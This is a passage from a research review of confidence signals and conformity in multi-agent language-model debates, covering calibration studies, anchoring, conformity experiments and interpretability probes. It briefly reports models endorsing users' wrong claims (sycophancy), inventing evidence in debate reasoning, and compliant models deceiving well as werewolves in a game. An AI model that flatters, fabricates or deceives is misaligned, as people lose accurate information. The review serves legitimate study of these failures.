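Even this small advantage seems to come from differences in overall ability. Suppose one model is much stronger than another and both can roughly estimate how hard a question is. Both correctly predict that they will succeed on easy questions and fail on very hard ones. On questions in between, only the stronger model predicts success, and only it succeeds. This produces a positive score even though neither model has any particular knowledge of itself. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, pairwise calibration disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. Confidence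 is most needed when the models are equally strong, because a group that knows which model is better can simply follow it.

In a check that resembles the second case in the opening example, they kept each model's claim and result on a question together but shuffled which of A's questions they compared with which of B's. This removes any shared sense of difficulty but leaves each model's own discrimination intact. The shuffled pairs had clearly higher pairwise calibration than the real ones, again except on MATH. So the models could discriminate to some extent, but almost all of that ability came from recognising the same questions as hard.

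Another result supports this explanation. For a representative model on each benchmark, Moran and Whiting asked the yes/no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as the model's confidence. The average claim of all the models, each asked once, predicted that model's successes better in six of seven comparisons and nearly tied in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUC was 0.62 for its own claims and 0.75 for the average. However, the models' shared sense of difficulty was a poor guide to disputed questions. On SQuAD, its correlation with actual difficulty fell from 0.59 to 0.23 once the researchers removed questions on which nearly all models agreed.

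### Why mathematics looked different

On MATH, the average pairwise calibration was 0.072, several pairs exceeded 0.3, and the effect persisted among models of similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting traced it to reasoning models, which often solved a problem when asked only whether they could, then reported how the attempt had gone. The effect was concentrated in pairs with one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median was 0.129. It wasn't statistically significant when both models were of the same type.

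Moran and Whiting treat this as a confound because they wanted to know whether a model can judge its abilities without using them. In a debate it is closer to the normal case, because an agent always attempts the question before stating its confidence. The mathematics result suggests that an attempt gives a model information it didn't have beforehand.

However, both agents in a debate make an attempt, and the pairs in which both models could make one gave no clear signal. This may be partly because of the yes/no format. Two models that have each found an answer will probably both say yes, even if one would put its confidence at 95% and the other at 60%. Moran and Whiting chose this format because models from different companies use graded scales so differently, but it leaves out the differences in degree that Lin and Hooi's debating agents could share.

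A model's explanation can also contain information that its yes or no answer leaves out. Moran and Whiting trained a simple program to predict success from features of the question and of the model's reasoning about whether it could answer, such as the number of words like "maybe" and "wait". On three of the six benchmarks, the program predicted success better than the model's repeated yes/no answers. For GPT-4o on MATH, the program's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the repeated answers. Agents in a debate read each other's text, so they could in principle pick up such clues, though the program had the advantage of training on questions with known results.

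### Confidence in an answer already given

Confidence can be much more informative once a model has an answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, and recorded the token probability it gave each option. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.88, compared with the 0.47 to 0.73 that Moran and Whiting found for models' claims about what they could answer.

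But the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the attempt, and some of the 0.88 may again reflect shared difficulty. The experimenters made the wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true latitude, so it was 30 degrees off for a city at 60 degrees north but only 2 degrees off for a city at 4 degrees. Questions with closer options are probably harder for any model, so two models could be unsure about the same cities.

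How well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones varies widely among newer models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured this in 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The AUC was 0.765 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.649 for GPT-5.4, but 0.793 for GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, so more capable models do not always do better on this measure. The AUC also varied by subject, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485, no better than chance, in its weakest area.

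*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with an AUC of 0.919 for GPT-5, but only 0.644 for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Each model answered 108 questions, and GPT-5 got 94.4% of them right, so its AUC depends on about six errors. This problem will grow as models improve, because there will be fewer wrong answers on which to measure whether confidence falls. The paper gives no AUC for GPT-5.5 in the same experiment, probably for this reason.

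According to Liu and colleagues, Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at assessing their own answers. Training specifically for confidence can help. Zhu and colleagues found this with their debating agents, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reached an AUC of about 0.75 with such training.

All these figures describe one model at a time, so they have the same limitation as the opening example. Two models can each have an AUC of 0.9 even if their confidence is nearly useless for showing which one is right when they disagree.

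### Different models use different parts of the scale

Even if models do have information about their own strengths, their numbers may not be comparable. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had three small models score educational work that human raters had already scored. This was their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Human raters agreed | Human raters disagreed |
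|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| Gemini Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| GPT Nano | 0.824 | 0.769 |

All three models were less confident on cases where the human raters disagreed, so each model's confidence partly reflects difficulty. But Gemini Lite was more confident on these disputed cases than either of the other models was on the clear ones. A group that always chose the most confident model's answer would choose Gemini Lite's almost every time.

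The same problem affects much larger models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on recognising an author's age from their writing. Average confidence ranged from 62.4% to 88.3% across the models. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed so close to its average of 88% that it contained almost no information about particular answers. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident on right answers (correlation 0.12), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident on wrong answers. Someone who saw only a confidence score could guess which model had produced it far more reliably than whether the answer was right.

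This is an unusual task, and models may be poor at estimating how well they do on it. Still, models often use only a few points of a confidence scale. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), Mistral Medium used essentially two, so many of its answers had the same confidence.

Correcting each model's confidence separately, as Lin and Hooi did with Platt scaling in their debates, can put the scores on a common scale. Lin and Hooi also directly counted what happens when two models disagree and one is right, which few experiments have done. After the correction, the right model usually had the higher score, but partly because the correction also captured which model was better at the problems. Moran and Whiting's results are a reason to repeat the count with two equally accurate models, so that a correction can't succeed just by favouring the stronger one.

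### How a debate changes the numbers

An agent's role in a debate can affect its confidence. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) set up debates about how to score student essays. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of scores and another looked for faults in that argument. GPT-5-mini then rated each agent's reasoning and flagged serious failures, such as invented evidence.

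Token probabilities tended to be higher where the reasoning got better ratings, but the average correlation was 0.34 for the agent that proposed a score and only 0.18 for its critic. The AUC for detecting responses with serious failures was 0.80 for the proposer and 0.63 for the critic. The proposer's token probabilities were also about 0.05 higher than the critic's through the middle of their responses. Both agents ran on the same model, so this gap must come from their different roles and prompts. A program that compared the raw probabilities would therefore tend to favour the proposer, even when the critic had found a mistake.

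These correlations are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest result for each kind of rating. They also didn't test whether high probabilities went with correct essay scores. Another model's rating of the reasoning is only a proxy for whether the score is correct.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested six open models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers attributed to a user. On questions with four options and only one right answer, confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The totals were roughly 135% to 243% when the answers were attributed to a user, and 198% to 315% when they were presented as the model's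 own.

If two disagreeing agents both inflate confidence in their own answers, the higher number may belong to the agent with the stronger bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* proposes showing a model its own answer as if a user had written it, then asking for its confidence. This made the models' confidence more accurate without training, and a program running a debate could do the same before sharing the number with the other agent.

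Kumaran and colleagues found a related bias, along with an opposite one that appears when another model disagrees. After Gemma gave its first answer about a city's latitude, they sent a second prompt that either showed or hid that answer. The prompt also gave advice from a fictional second model, along with that model's accuracy. In some runs the advice was blank.

Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on average when the advice was blank and its first answer was hidden. Showing Gemma its first answer, which adds no evidence, made it overconfident by 21 points. In a separate test, the experimenters showed Gemma a wrong answer as if it were its own, and Gemma usually changed it, so it wasn't simply copying whatever the prompt contained.

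Opposing advice had too large an effect in the other direction. Suppose a model is 80% sure of option B, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time chooses A. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so the model should stay with B at 63%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as this rule prescribes. A shift of that size would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to A. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose choice between two options is worth no more than a coin toss, made Gemma switch more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

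Showing Gemma its first answer partly masked its overreaction to opposing advice. It changed its answer after such advice in 39% of cases when it could see the first answer, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. The overreaction remained after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for the boost from seeing its own answer. They found similar biases in GPT-4o. These are older models, and the advice they received consisted of an answer and an accuracy rate, which is much simpler than a peer's argument.

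In a debate, both biases would act at once. An agent usually sees its own earlier answer, which raises its confidence, and any disagreement from peers lowers it. Its second-round confidence therefore depends partly on how many peers agreed with it. This would help explain why *More Debate, Same Evidence* found that second-round confidence barely tracked correctness. Confidence recorded before agents read one another's answers should be a better guide to which agent is right, and a program can save it for later use.

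The kind of confidence the program saves also matters. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that token probabilities track the evidence for an answer and its correctness, while stated confidence better reflects how ready the model is to commit to the answer. An agent can be ready to commit to a wrong answer, and a peer that reads "95%" can't tell whether the agent is correct or only ready to commit.

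### Errors that both models are sure of

Comparing confidence can't show which model is right when both are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku both got the same 15 questions wrong, and on 10 of them they gave the same wrong answer, about twice as many as expected by chance. Sampled confidence in shared wrong answers averaged 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70 to 0.87 for the Claude models. The study is small and exploratory, and some of the "wrong" answers may reflect mistakes in the answer key. But if the result holds more widely, two models from different companies can both be highly confident in the same wrong answer.

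*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a way to catch confident errors without asking any model to judge itself. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the method measures how improbable each token is under the second model. An answer whose tokens are less probable is more likely to be wrong, regardless of the first model's confidence. This could help when two models report equal confidence in their own answers, provided that the second model has learned something the first hasn't. If both have learned the same mistake, both will assign the wrong answer a high probability.

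## Why an agent gives up its answer

Agents that disagree change their answers after reading each other, even though confidence is often a poor guide to which of them is right. An agent might have changed its answer on a second attempt anyway, it might have conformed to its peers, or their reasons might have persuaded it. In an ordinary debate, these causes are hard to tell apart, but they need different remedies. Hiding peers' answers would not help an agent that changes its answer on its own, and it would block the corrections that come from good arguments.

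### From Asch's groups to language models

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many people went along with the group at least some of the time, but far fewer did so when one of the actors disagreed with the others.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a similar test for language models, called BenchForm, from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone and then again after six peers, whose answers the experimenters control. In the simplest version, all six give the same wrong answer. In two others, the model first takes part in five discussions with the same peers, who are either right in all five and then wrong, or the reverse. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct.

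The table gives the percentage of questions that each model got right alone but wrong with peers.

| | Peers wrong, no history | Peers wrong after being right | Peers right after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

The last column looks more like distrust, although Weng and colleagues count all three as conformity. In that column, the model abandoned a right answer that all six peers shared, apparently because they had been wrong before.

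The other two columns may also include changes that peers didn't cause, since the model was answering each question a second time. Asking the model why it changed an answer doesn't settle whether peers were the cause. When Weng and colleagues questioned two models about answers they had changed, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence of others in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B did so in 7 of 260. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that models usually justified such changes by the content of the question, even when the experimenters had caused them by inserting a wrong answer into the prompt. Separating the causes requires comparison runs.

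### Three runs from the same first answer

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, even at the setting that makes output least random. Eight of these had no second-round data, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs.

For each pair, the program ran the second round three times, starting each time from the agent's first answer. In one run, the agent reconsidered its answer alone, as in a reflection control. In another, it saw its four peers' answers without their reasons. In the third, it saw the answers and the reasons. The runs were separate, so the agent had no record of one during another.

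Hao and colleagues then classified each pair by applying these rules in order. If the agent changed its answer when alone, they counted the pair as unstable, whatever happened in the other runs. If it kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only answers, they counted the pair as conformity. If it changed only after also seeing reasons, they attributed the change to the reasons. The last three columns show how the changes in each row affected correctness.

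| | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when alone | 1,923 | 37.0% | 23.5% | 37.8% | 38.7% |
| Adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers only | 960 | 18.5% | 30.7% | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after seeing reasons | 487 | 9.4% | 34.1% | 30.0% | 35.9% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% | | | |

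The largest group of answer changes also occurred without peers. Agents that saw only their peers' answers changed their own in 2,436 cases. In 55% of these, the same agent also changed its answer when alone, though not always to the same one.

Of the 3,277 pairs that were stable when alone, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer without seeing any reason for it. This conformity corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled.

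By contrast, the 487 changes that agents made only after seeing their peers' reasons lost more right answers (166) than they gained (146). This gap is small enough that it could easily be due to chance. It also doesn't show that reasons do harm overall, because it covers only agents that hadn't changed their answers after seeing their peers' answers alone. Across all 5,200 pairs, individual accuracy was 36.9% at first, 42.2% after reflection, 44.5% after seeing peers' answers and 45.9% after seeing their reasons too.

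The shares are less precise than they look because answers vary between runs. Some agents that kept their answer in the first comparison would have changed it if the comparison had been repeated, so some of the changes attributed to answers or reasons are probably noise. In a separate check on graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked simply to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Part of an agent's apparent instability therefore comes from the instruction to reconsider.

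The shares also vary greatly between models. On MMLU-Pro, reflection alone changed 11.9% of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. GPT-4o is an old model, and its figures shouldn't be treated as typical of models in general.

Even the conformity row may include changes that aren't social. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, a single unattributed wrong answer in the prompt changed models' answers in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave the wrong answer. The rate was 74.7% when the unattributed answer appeared six times and 62.7% when six speakers gave it. So a model may switch partly because an answer appears in its prompt, and the number of peers who hold that answer may matter less than it seems.

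### Who had a right answer to follow

An agent can't correct itself by copying a peer if every peer is wrong. Of the agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it when alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right.

Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that began right with agents that began wrong but had at least one peer who was right. They weighted the two groups so that agents' first answers had the same amount of peer support in both. After seeing only their peers' answers, about 24% of the first group gave up a right answer, and 33% of the second group corrected a wrong one. When peers also gave reasons, the figures were 32% and 40%. Showing reasons increased harmful and helpful changes by nearly the same amount, so it did not make agents noticeably better at telling which peers to follow.

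In another test, the experimenters chose the four peers' answers themselves. Agents ended up right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. One right peer helped a little, but accuracy rose much more when at least half the peers were right.

These individual changes cancelled out in the group vote. The majority answer was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions both after reflection and after agents read one another's reasons. Reading reasons corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

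### What a peer has to send

To see which parts of a message persuade, Hao and colleagues gave agents a single peer with a wrong answer and varied only what the peer wrote. The prompt told the agent that its own earlier answer was the correct one. The peer sent either its answer alone, the answer with an assertion that it was correct, the answer with general text that did nothing to solve the question, or the answer with a plausible but wrong argument. These are the percentages of agents that adopted the wrong answer:

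| The peer sends | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| An assertion that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| An invalid argument | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The rates are high because the 500 test cases come from questions on which a debate had already seemed to mislead GPT-4o, so they don't show how often agents would give up their answers in ordinary debates. In about half of the cases, the agent also hadn't really given the correct "earlier answer" attributed to it. But the messages within each column can still be compared, and a plausible argument was the most effective in all three columns.

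An invalid argument made GPT-4o give up its answer more often than a bare assertion did. It made DeepSeek-V4-Flash do so less often and made little difference to Qwen3-Plus. GPT-4o seems to have responded partly to text that merely looked like reasoning. But the arguments were longer than the other messages, so length could explain some of their effect.

When an agent states high confidence without explaining it, the message is close to a bare assertion that its answer is correct. Such an assertion added almost nothing for GPT-4o but 14 points for Qwen3-Plus. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compares 23 models and reports that stated reasons persuaded them, whereas assertions of confidence tended to make them more suspicious. If that is typical, agents may gain little from sharing raw confidence, even when it is informative.

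### Prompts that discourage switching

Agents that resist wrong arguments may also resist right ones. Hao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using information available after the first round. It did fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, but its predictions didn't indicate whether the change would help. A separate model trained to predict only harmful changes reached an AUC of 0.66.

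The fifth of agents most likely to switch then received a prompt that encouraged independence. The prompt mainly made them switch less. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, corrections by 2.1, and changes from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with a margin of error from a 3.5-point loss to a 2.0-point gain.

The same approach did work when the experimenters used the answer key to select agents. From the agents that had started with the right answer and kept it when alone, they chose those most at risk of switching, and the prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Without an answer key, a program would need another way to check which agents are right, and a program that could do that might not need the debate.

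Weng and colleagues tried another simple remedy, asking models to double-check, with mixed results. It cut the rate at which Llama 3 70B adopted a wrong answer from previously reliable peers from 44.4% to 22.8%. For Qwen2 72B, the rate rose from 30.5% to 45.0%, because the model often switched from its first answer to the majority's when it reflected.

### The new answer often comes before the explanation

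In the debates among small models described earlier, Batra and colleagues tested whether an agent's revised answer depends on the reasoning it writes just before it. They made agents answer immediately, before writing anything, and compared that answer with the one the agents gave after writing their reasoning in full.

The analysis covered only cases in which the agent eventually changed its answer. On Qwen3.5-9B, the new answer was already present at the start in 65.4% of the changes that followed a debate message, compared with 22.3% of the changes made during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. In many debates, then, the model has effectively settled on the new answer before it gives its explanation. The switch in Du and colleagues' concert debate could be an example.

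Two controls on Qwen make this more convincing. When Batra and colleagues replaced the agent's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, the gap between debate and reflection remained. When they instead inserted reasoning about an unrelated question, the gap shrank from 43 points to under 5. The early answer is therefore fragile enough that irrelevant reasoning can disturb it.

The peers' reasoning mattered too. Batra and colleagues also edited the incoming messages so that agents saw either the peers' final answers or their reasoning without the final line. They measured the change in the natural logarithm of the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own, in units called logits. On Qwen, the answers alone shifted the log-odds by 0.59 logits and the reasoning alone by 1.31, which is 69% of the two shifts combined.

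For an agent split evenly between the two answers, a shift of 0.59 logits would raise the probability of the peer's answer from 50% to 64%, and a shift of 1.31 would raise it to 79%. Gemma's share for reasoning was 60%. The percentage is harder to interpret for Gemma and Llama because their two separate effects did not add up to the effect of the full message.

The apparent conflict with Hao and colleagues' finding that most peer-driven changes needed only the peers' answers may come from differences in measurement. Hao and colleagues never showed reasons without answers, and they attributed a change to reasons only if answers alone had failed to produce it. The two measures also differ in how they count changes that either answers or reasons could produce. Reasoning almost always makes clear which answer it supports, even without the final line, so part of the 69% may be the influence of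 the answer itself.

Batra and colleagues also found that an agent gives more weight to text labelled as its own. They swapped the labels on two responses without changing their text, so that a peer's response appeared as the agent's previous one. This shifted the answer towards the response now labelled as the agent's own by 0.75 logits on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. Moving a response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

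### Yielding in words while still representing the premise

Even a sudden switch doesn't show what happened to the information behind the original answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for that information inside the model, using questions that take two steps, such as completing the sentence "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". To reach Madrid, the model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. The agent first answers correctly alone. Three scripted peers then give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again.

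A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces an internal state. A technique called the Jacobian lens translates such a state into the words it makes the model more likely to write. Ni and Zou applied it just before the agent's second answer and checked whether the unspoken premise, here "Spain", was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens out of at least 128,000. They averaged the results over a set of layers chosen in advance and subtracted the result for an unrelated place or institution. A score near 0 means the premise ranked in the top 100 about as often as the unrelated term, and the highest possible score is 1.

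One version of the test kept the agent's first answer in the conversation, and the other replaced it with "(answer submitted)". The premise scores cover only agents that gave up their first answer.

| | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
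| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Agents that gave up their answer often still represented its premise. The evidence was clearest for Qwen3.5-4B, although it came from only 54 agents. In Llama, the premise was barely detectable unless the experimenters hid the first answer.

Hiding the first answer raised yielding in Qwen3.5-4B from 8% to 89%. Kumaran and colleagues found the same kind of anchoring to a visible first answer when Gemma faced opposing advice. An agent that can't see its first answer has no earlier position to give up, so it is in effect answering a new question after reading three wrong answers. Llama, however, yielded less often when its first answer was hidden. Two debate systems that use the same model could therefore show very different levels of conformity just because one keeps the agent's earlier answers in the prompt.

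How often agents gave in also depended on what their peers claimed. When the peers stated a wrong premise, for example that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy, agents gave in at least as often as when the peers stated only a wrong answer. When the peers stated the right premise and then a wrong capital, the rate fell to between 0% and 8% in three of the models but hardly changed in Gemma.

### What this shows about belief

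The premise score shows that the model still computes "Spain" when it processes text about the Sagrada Familia, which it may do automatically. The results with the first answer hidden support this reading, because the agents there could derive the premise from the question alone. Computing a step towards an answer is different from judging the answer correct, and Ni and Zou don't claim that these agents privately believe one thing and say another.

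A stronger test is whether the premise can still affect the answer. Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and pushed their internal states towards the original premise. In Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer became the model's most likely one in 41% of trials, compared with 8% when they pushed towards an unrelated premise. The figures were 19% and 9% in the larger Qwen model, and the push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou chose the strength that worked best after seeing the results, so these figures probably overstate the effect. At most, the results show that Qwen agents kept information they could still use.

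A low score doesn't show that an agent was persuaded either. In another control, a coordinator told every agent which answer to report, regardless of the agent's own view. The score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to almost zero in the other three models, although no one gave the agents a reason to change their view. An agent that is told what to say may not work out its own answer.

The method also works only on facts that a model knows completely, which make up between 3% and 9% of the original set. Three of the models never gave up their answers on questions about capitals, so the evidence comes mostly from other questions, such as which country contains the city where a person was born. The peers also repeated one sentence word for word and gave no real arguments.

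Using agents' internal states didn't improve group decisions. Ni and Zou had three copies of each model debate freely, and compared a vote on the agents' stated answers with a vote on the answers that ranked highest internally. After the first exchange, the internal vote was 2 to 8 points less accurate for every model. An agent's abandoned premise therefore isn't a better answer, though it may be a useful sign that agreement is shallow.

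### One peer with the right answer

A lone dissenter can reduce conformity among language models, as in Asch's experiments with people, and the effect is very large in at least one model. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly with high probability when alone. When three other models argued for the same wrong answer, Llama adopted it 75.8% of the time. When one of the three argued for the right answer instead, Llama adopted the wrong answer 5.3% of the time.

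Replacing a wrong peer with a right one also leaves fewer wrong peers, but that explains little of the drop. In a version with four peers, one right peer was usually enough to protect Llama's original answer even when the other three were wrong. Llama gave way 12.8% of the time in that case, against 80.3% when all four were wrong.

A dissenter who stated the right answer without arguing for it still achieved 80% to 90% of the effect. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* also attributes the effect to what the dissenter says rather than to the break in unanimity. But the effect was much smaller across its 23 models, at 7.5 points on MMLU and 16.0 points on a set of short factual questions. Those models were harder to sway in the first place, and four wrong peers reversed only 22.8% of their right answers on MMLU.

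Another reason Llama was so easily swayed is that the peers' messages ended with a line saying that all three models agreed. Without the line or the models' names, the same arguments changed Llama's answer 35.8% of the time. Restoring only the line raised the figure to 81.0%. The line can't appear when a peer dissents, so its absence may account for some of the dissenter's effect. The prompt also made Llama answer immediately, with no room to reason.

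The apparent source of the messages also mattered, as in Batra and colleagues' relabelling test. When the peers' arguments appeared as Llama's own earlier messages, it adopted the wrong answer 97.8% of the time with three wrong peers and 24.5% with one dissenter. Deliberately weak arguments still succeeded 93.0% of the time when presented this way, compared with 30.3% when attributed to named peers.

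Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested whether training on human preferences makes models too agreeable, as Du and colleagues suspected. They compared four families of models before and after this training. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the model gave way at least as often before the training as after it. The tendency therefore seems to begin in the initial training on text, and preference training may reduce it somewhat.

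A dissenting peer doesn't always protect an agent from conforming. When Weng and colleagues had one of six previously reliable peers give the right answer, Qwen2 72B followed the other five to a wrong answer about 40% of the time, up from about 30% without the dissenter. The researchers offer no firm explanation.

An ally can also make an agent more confident in its position on questions with no right answer. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) put agents in groups of four to discuss moral questions. Of the five models classed as more capable, three were most confident in their initial position when one peer supported it and two opposed it, rather than when all three supported it. When all three peers opposed it, the more capable models gave up their position 41.5% of the time and the less capable ones 91.5%.

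In the factual tests, the experimenters always knew which peer to make right, but in a real debate no peer is guaranteed to be right. A correct peer also can't help an agent resist a wrong majority in a group of three, because two agents with the right answer are already the majority.

### Track records, experts and compliant models

A group could instead try to get its agents to trust the peers most likely to be right. Batra and colleagues varied whether the prompt described a peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and whether it gave the peer's track record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown. The table shows how much a better description changed the odds of an agent adopting the peer's answer, in logits.

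| | From ordinary person to professor | From poor to strong track record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 1.91 |

Track record had more influence than status in every model. An agent described as a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. This is encouraging for the exchange of confidence, because a program can measure an agent's record on questions with known answers and pass it on. But these records were invented and the agents could not check them, so a false record would presumably be just as persuasive as a true one.

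Batra and colleagues cite *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that explicit rankings of peers can redirect influence. The rankings are based on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's wrong claim, rather than on general accuracy. One measure is how often an agent endorses the claim even though it disagreed when asked privately. Agents can use such a ranking to decide whose agreement to discount, but a peer that rarely endorses users' wrong claims can still make errors of its own.

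Agents may not use information about a peer's record well without help. Batra and colleagues also cite *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), by Pappu and colleagues, for the finding that self-organising teams can fail to give more weight to a member they know to be an expert. Although a single line about a peer's record can change an agent's answer in a controlled prompt, a team in open discussion may still average its expert's answer with the others.

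Models also differ in how readily they go along with others. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire about everyday decisions to place models on a scale from compliant to persuasive. The models then played Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify hidden werewolves through discussion and voting. When roles were assigned at random, the more persuasive models won 40% to 51% of their games, while the more compliant ones won 54% to 57%. The more compliant models also identified other players' roles more accurately.

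Compliant models were also better at deceiving. The werewolves won 45% of games in their two best line-ups, where compliant models played them, and 10% in their two worst, where persuasive models did. Each line-up played only 20 games, and the models also differ in general ability, so compliance may not be the cause. He and colleagues also didn't measure how often a model changed its answer. A model that scores as compliant on the questionnaire may listen well without giving up its own conclusions.

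## Do pairs and trios of language models gain from discussion as people do?

An agent that switches to its partner's answer gains only if the partner is right more often than it is on the questions where it switches. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) estimated how much groups could gain this way, then had them discuss medical multiple-choice questions. They compared pairs and a trio of language models with trios of medical students and with pairs of a student and a model. Discussion helped the groups that included people. Groups made up only of models had nothing to gain according to the estimate, and the best model in most of these groups didn't improve.

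### Measuring what a partner could add

The estimate, called potential conversation synergy, uses only the answers that agents give before they talk. For a pair, it groups the questions by the better agent's confidence and compares the two agents' accuracy at each confidence level. The potential gain is how much the better agent's accuracy would rise if it took its partner's answer at exactly those levels where the partner is more accurate.

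Suppose agent A answers 100 questions. It is sure of 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and unsure of the other 20, of which 8 are right, so its accuracy is 80%. Its partner does worse than A on the first 80 questions but gets 12 of the other 20 right. If A takes the partner's answer whenever it is unsure, it gets 84 questions right, a potential gain of 4 points. If the partner gets only 7 of those 20 right, A does better keeping its own answers.

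This holds even if the partner's 7 right answers are all on questions that A gets wrong. Between them, the two agents would then have right answers to 15 of the 20 questions. But A is equally unsure of all 20, so its confidence can't show which 7 of the partner's answers to take.

In symbols, let *n* be the number of questions at one confidence level and *N* the total number of questions. That level contributes

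100 × (*n*/*N*) × max(0, partner's accuracy − better agent's accuracy)

percentage points, and the potential gain is the sum over all levels. In the example, the unsure level contributes 100 × (20/100) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 4.

For a trio, the baseline is the answer that two members share. Sheffer and colleagues take the questions on which one member disagrees with the other two and sort them by the dissenter's confidence. The potential gain comes from following the dissenter at confidence levels where dissenters are right more often than majorities.

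### What happened when they talked

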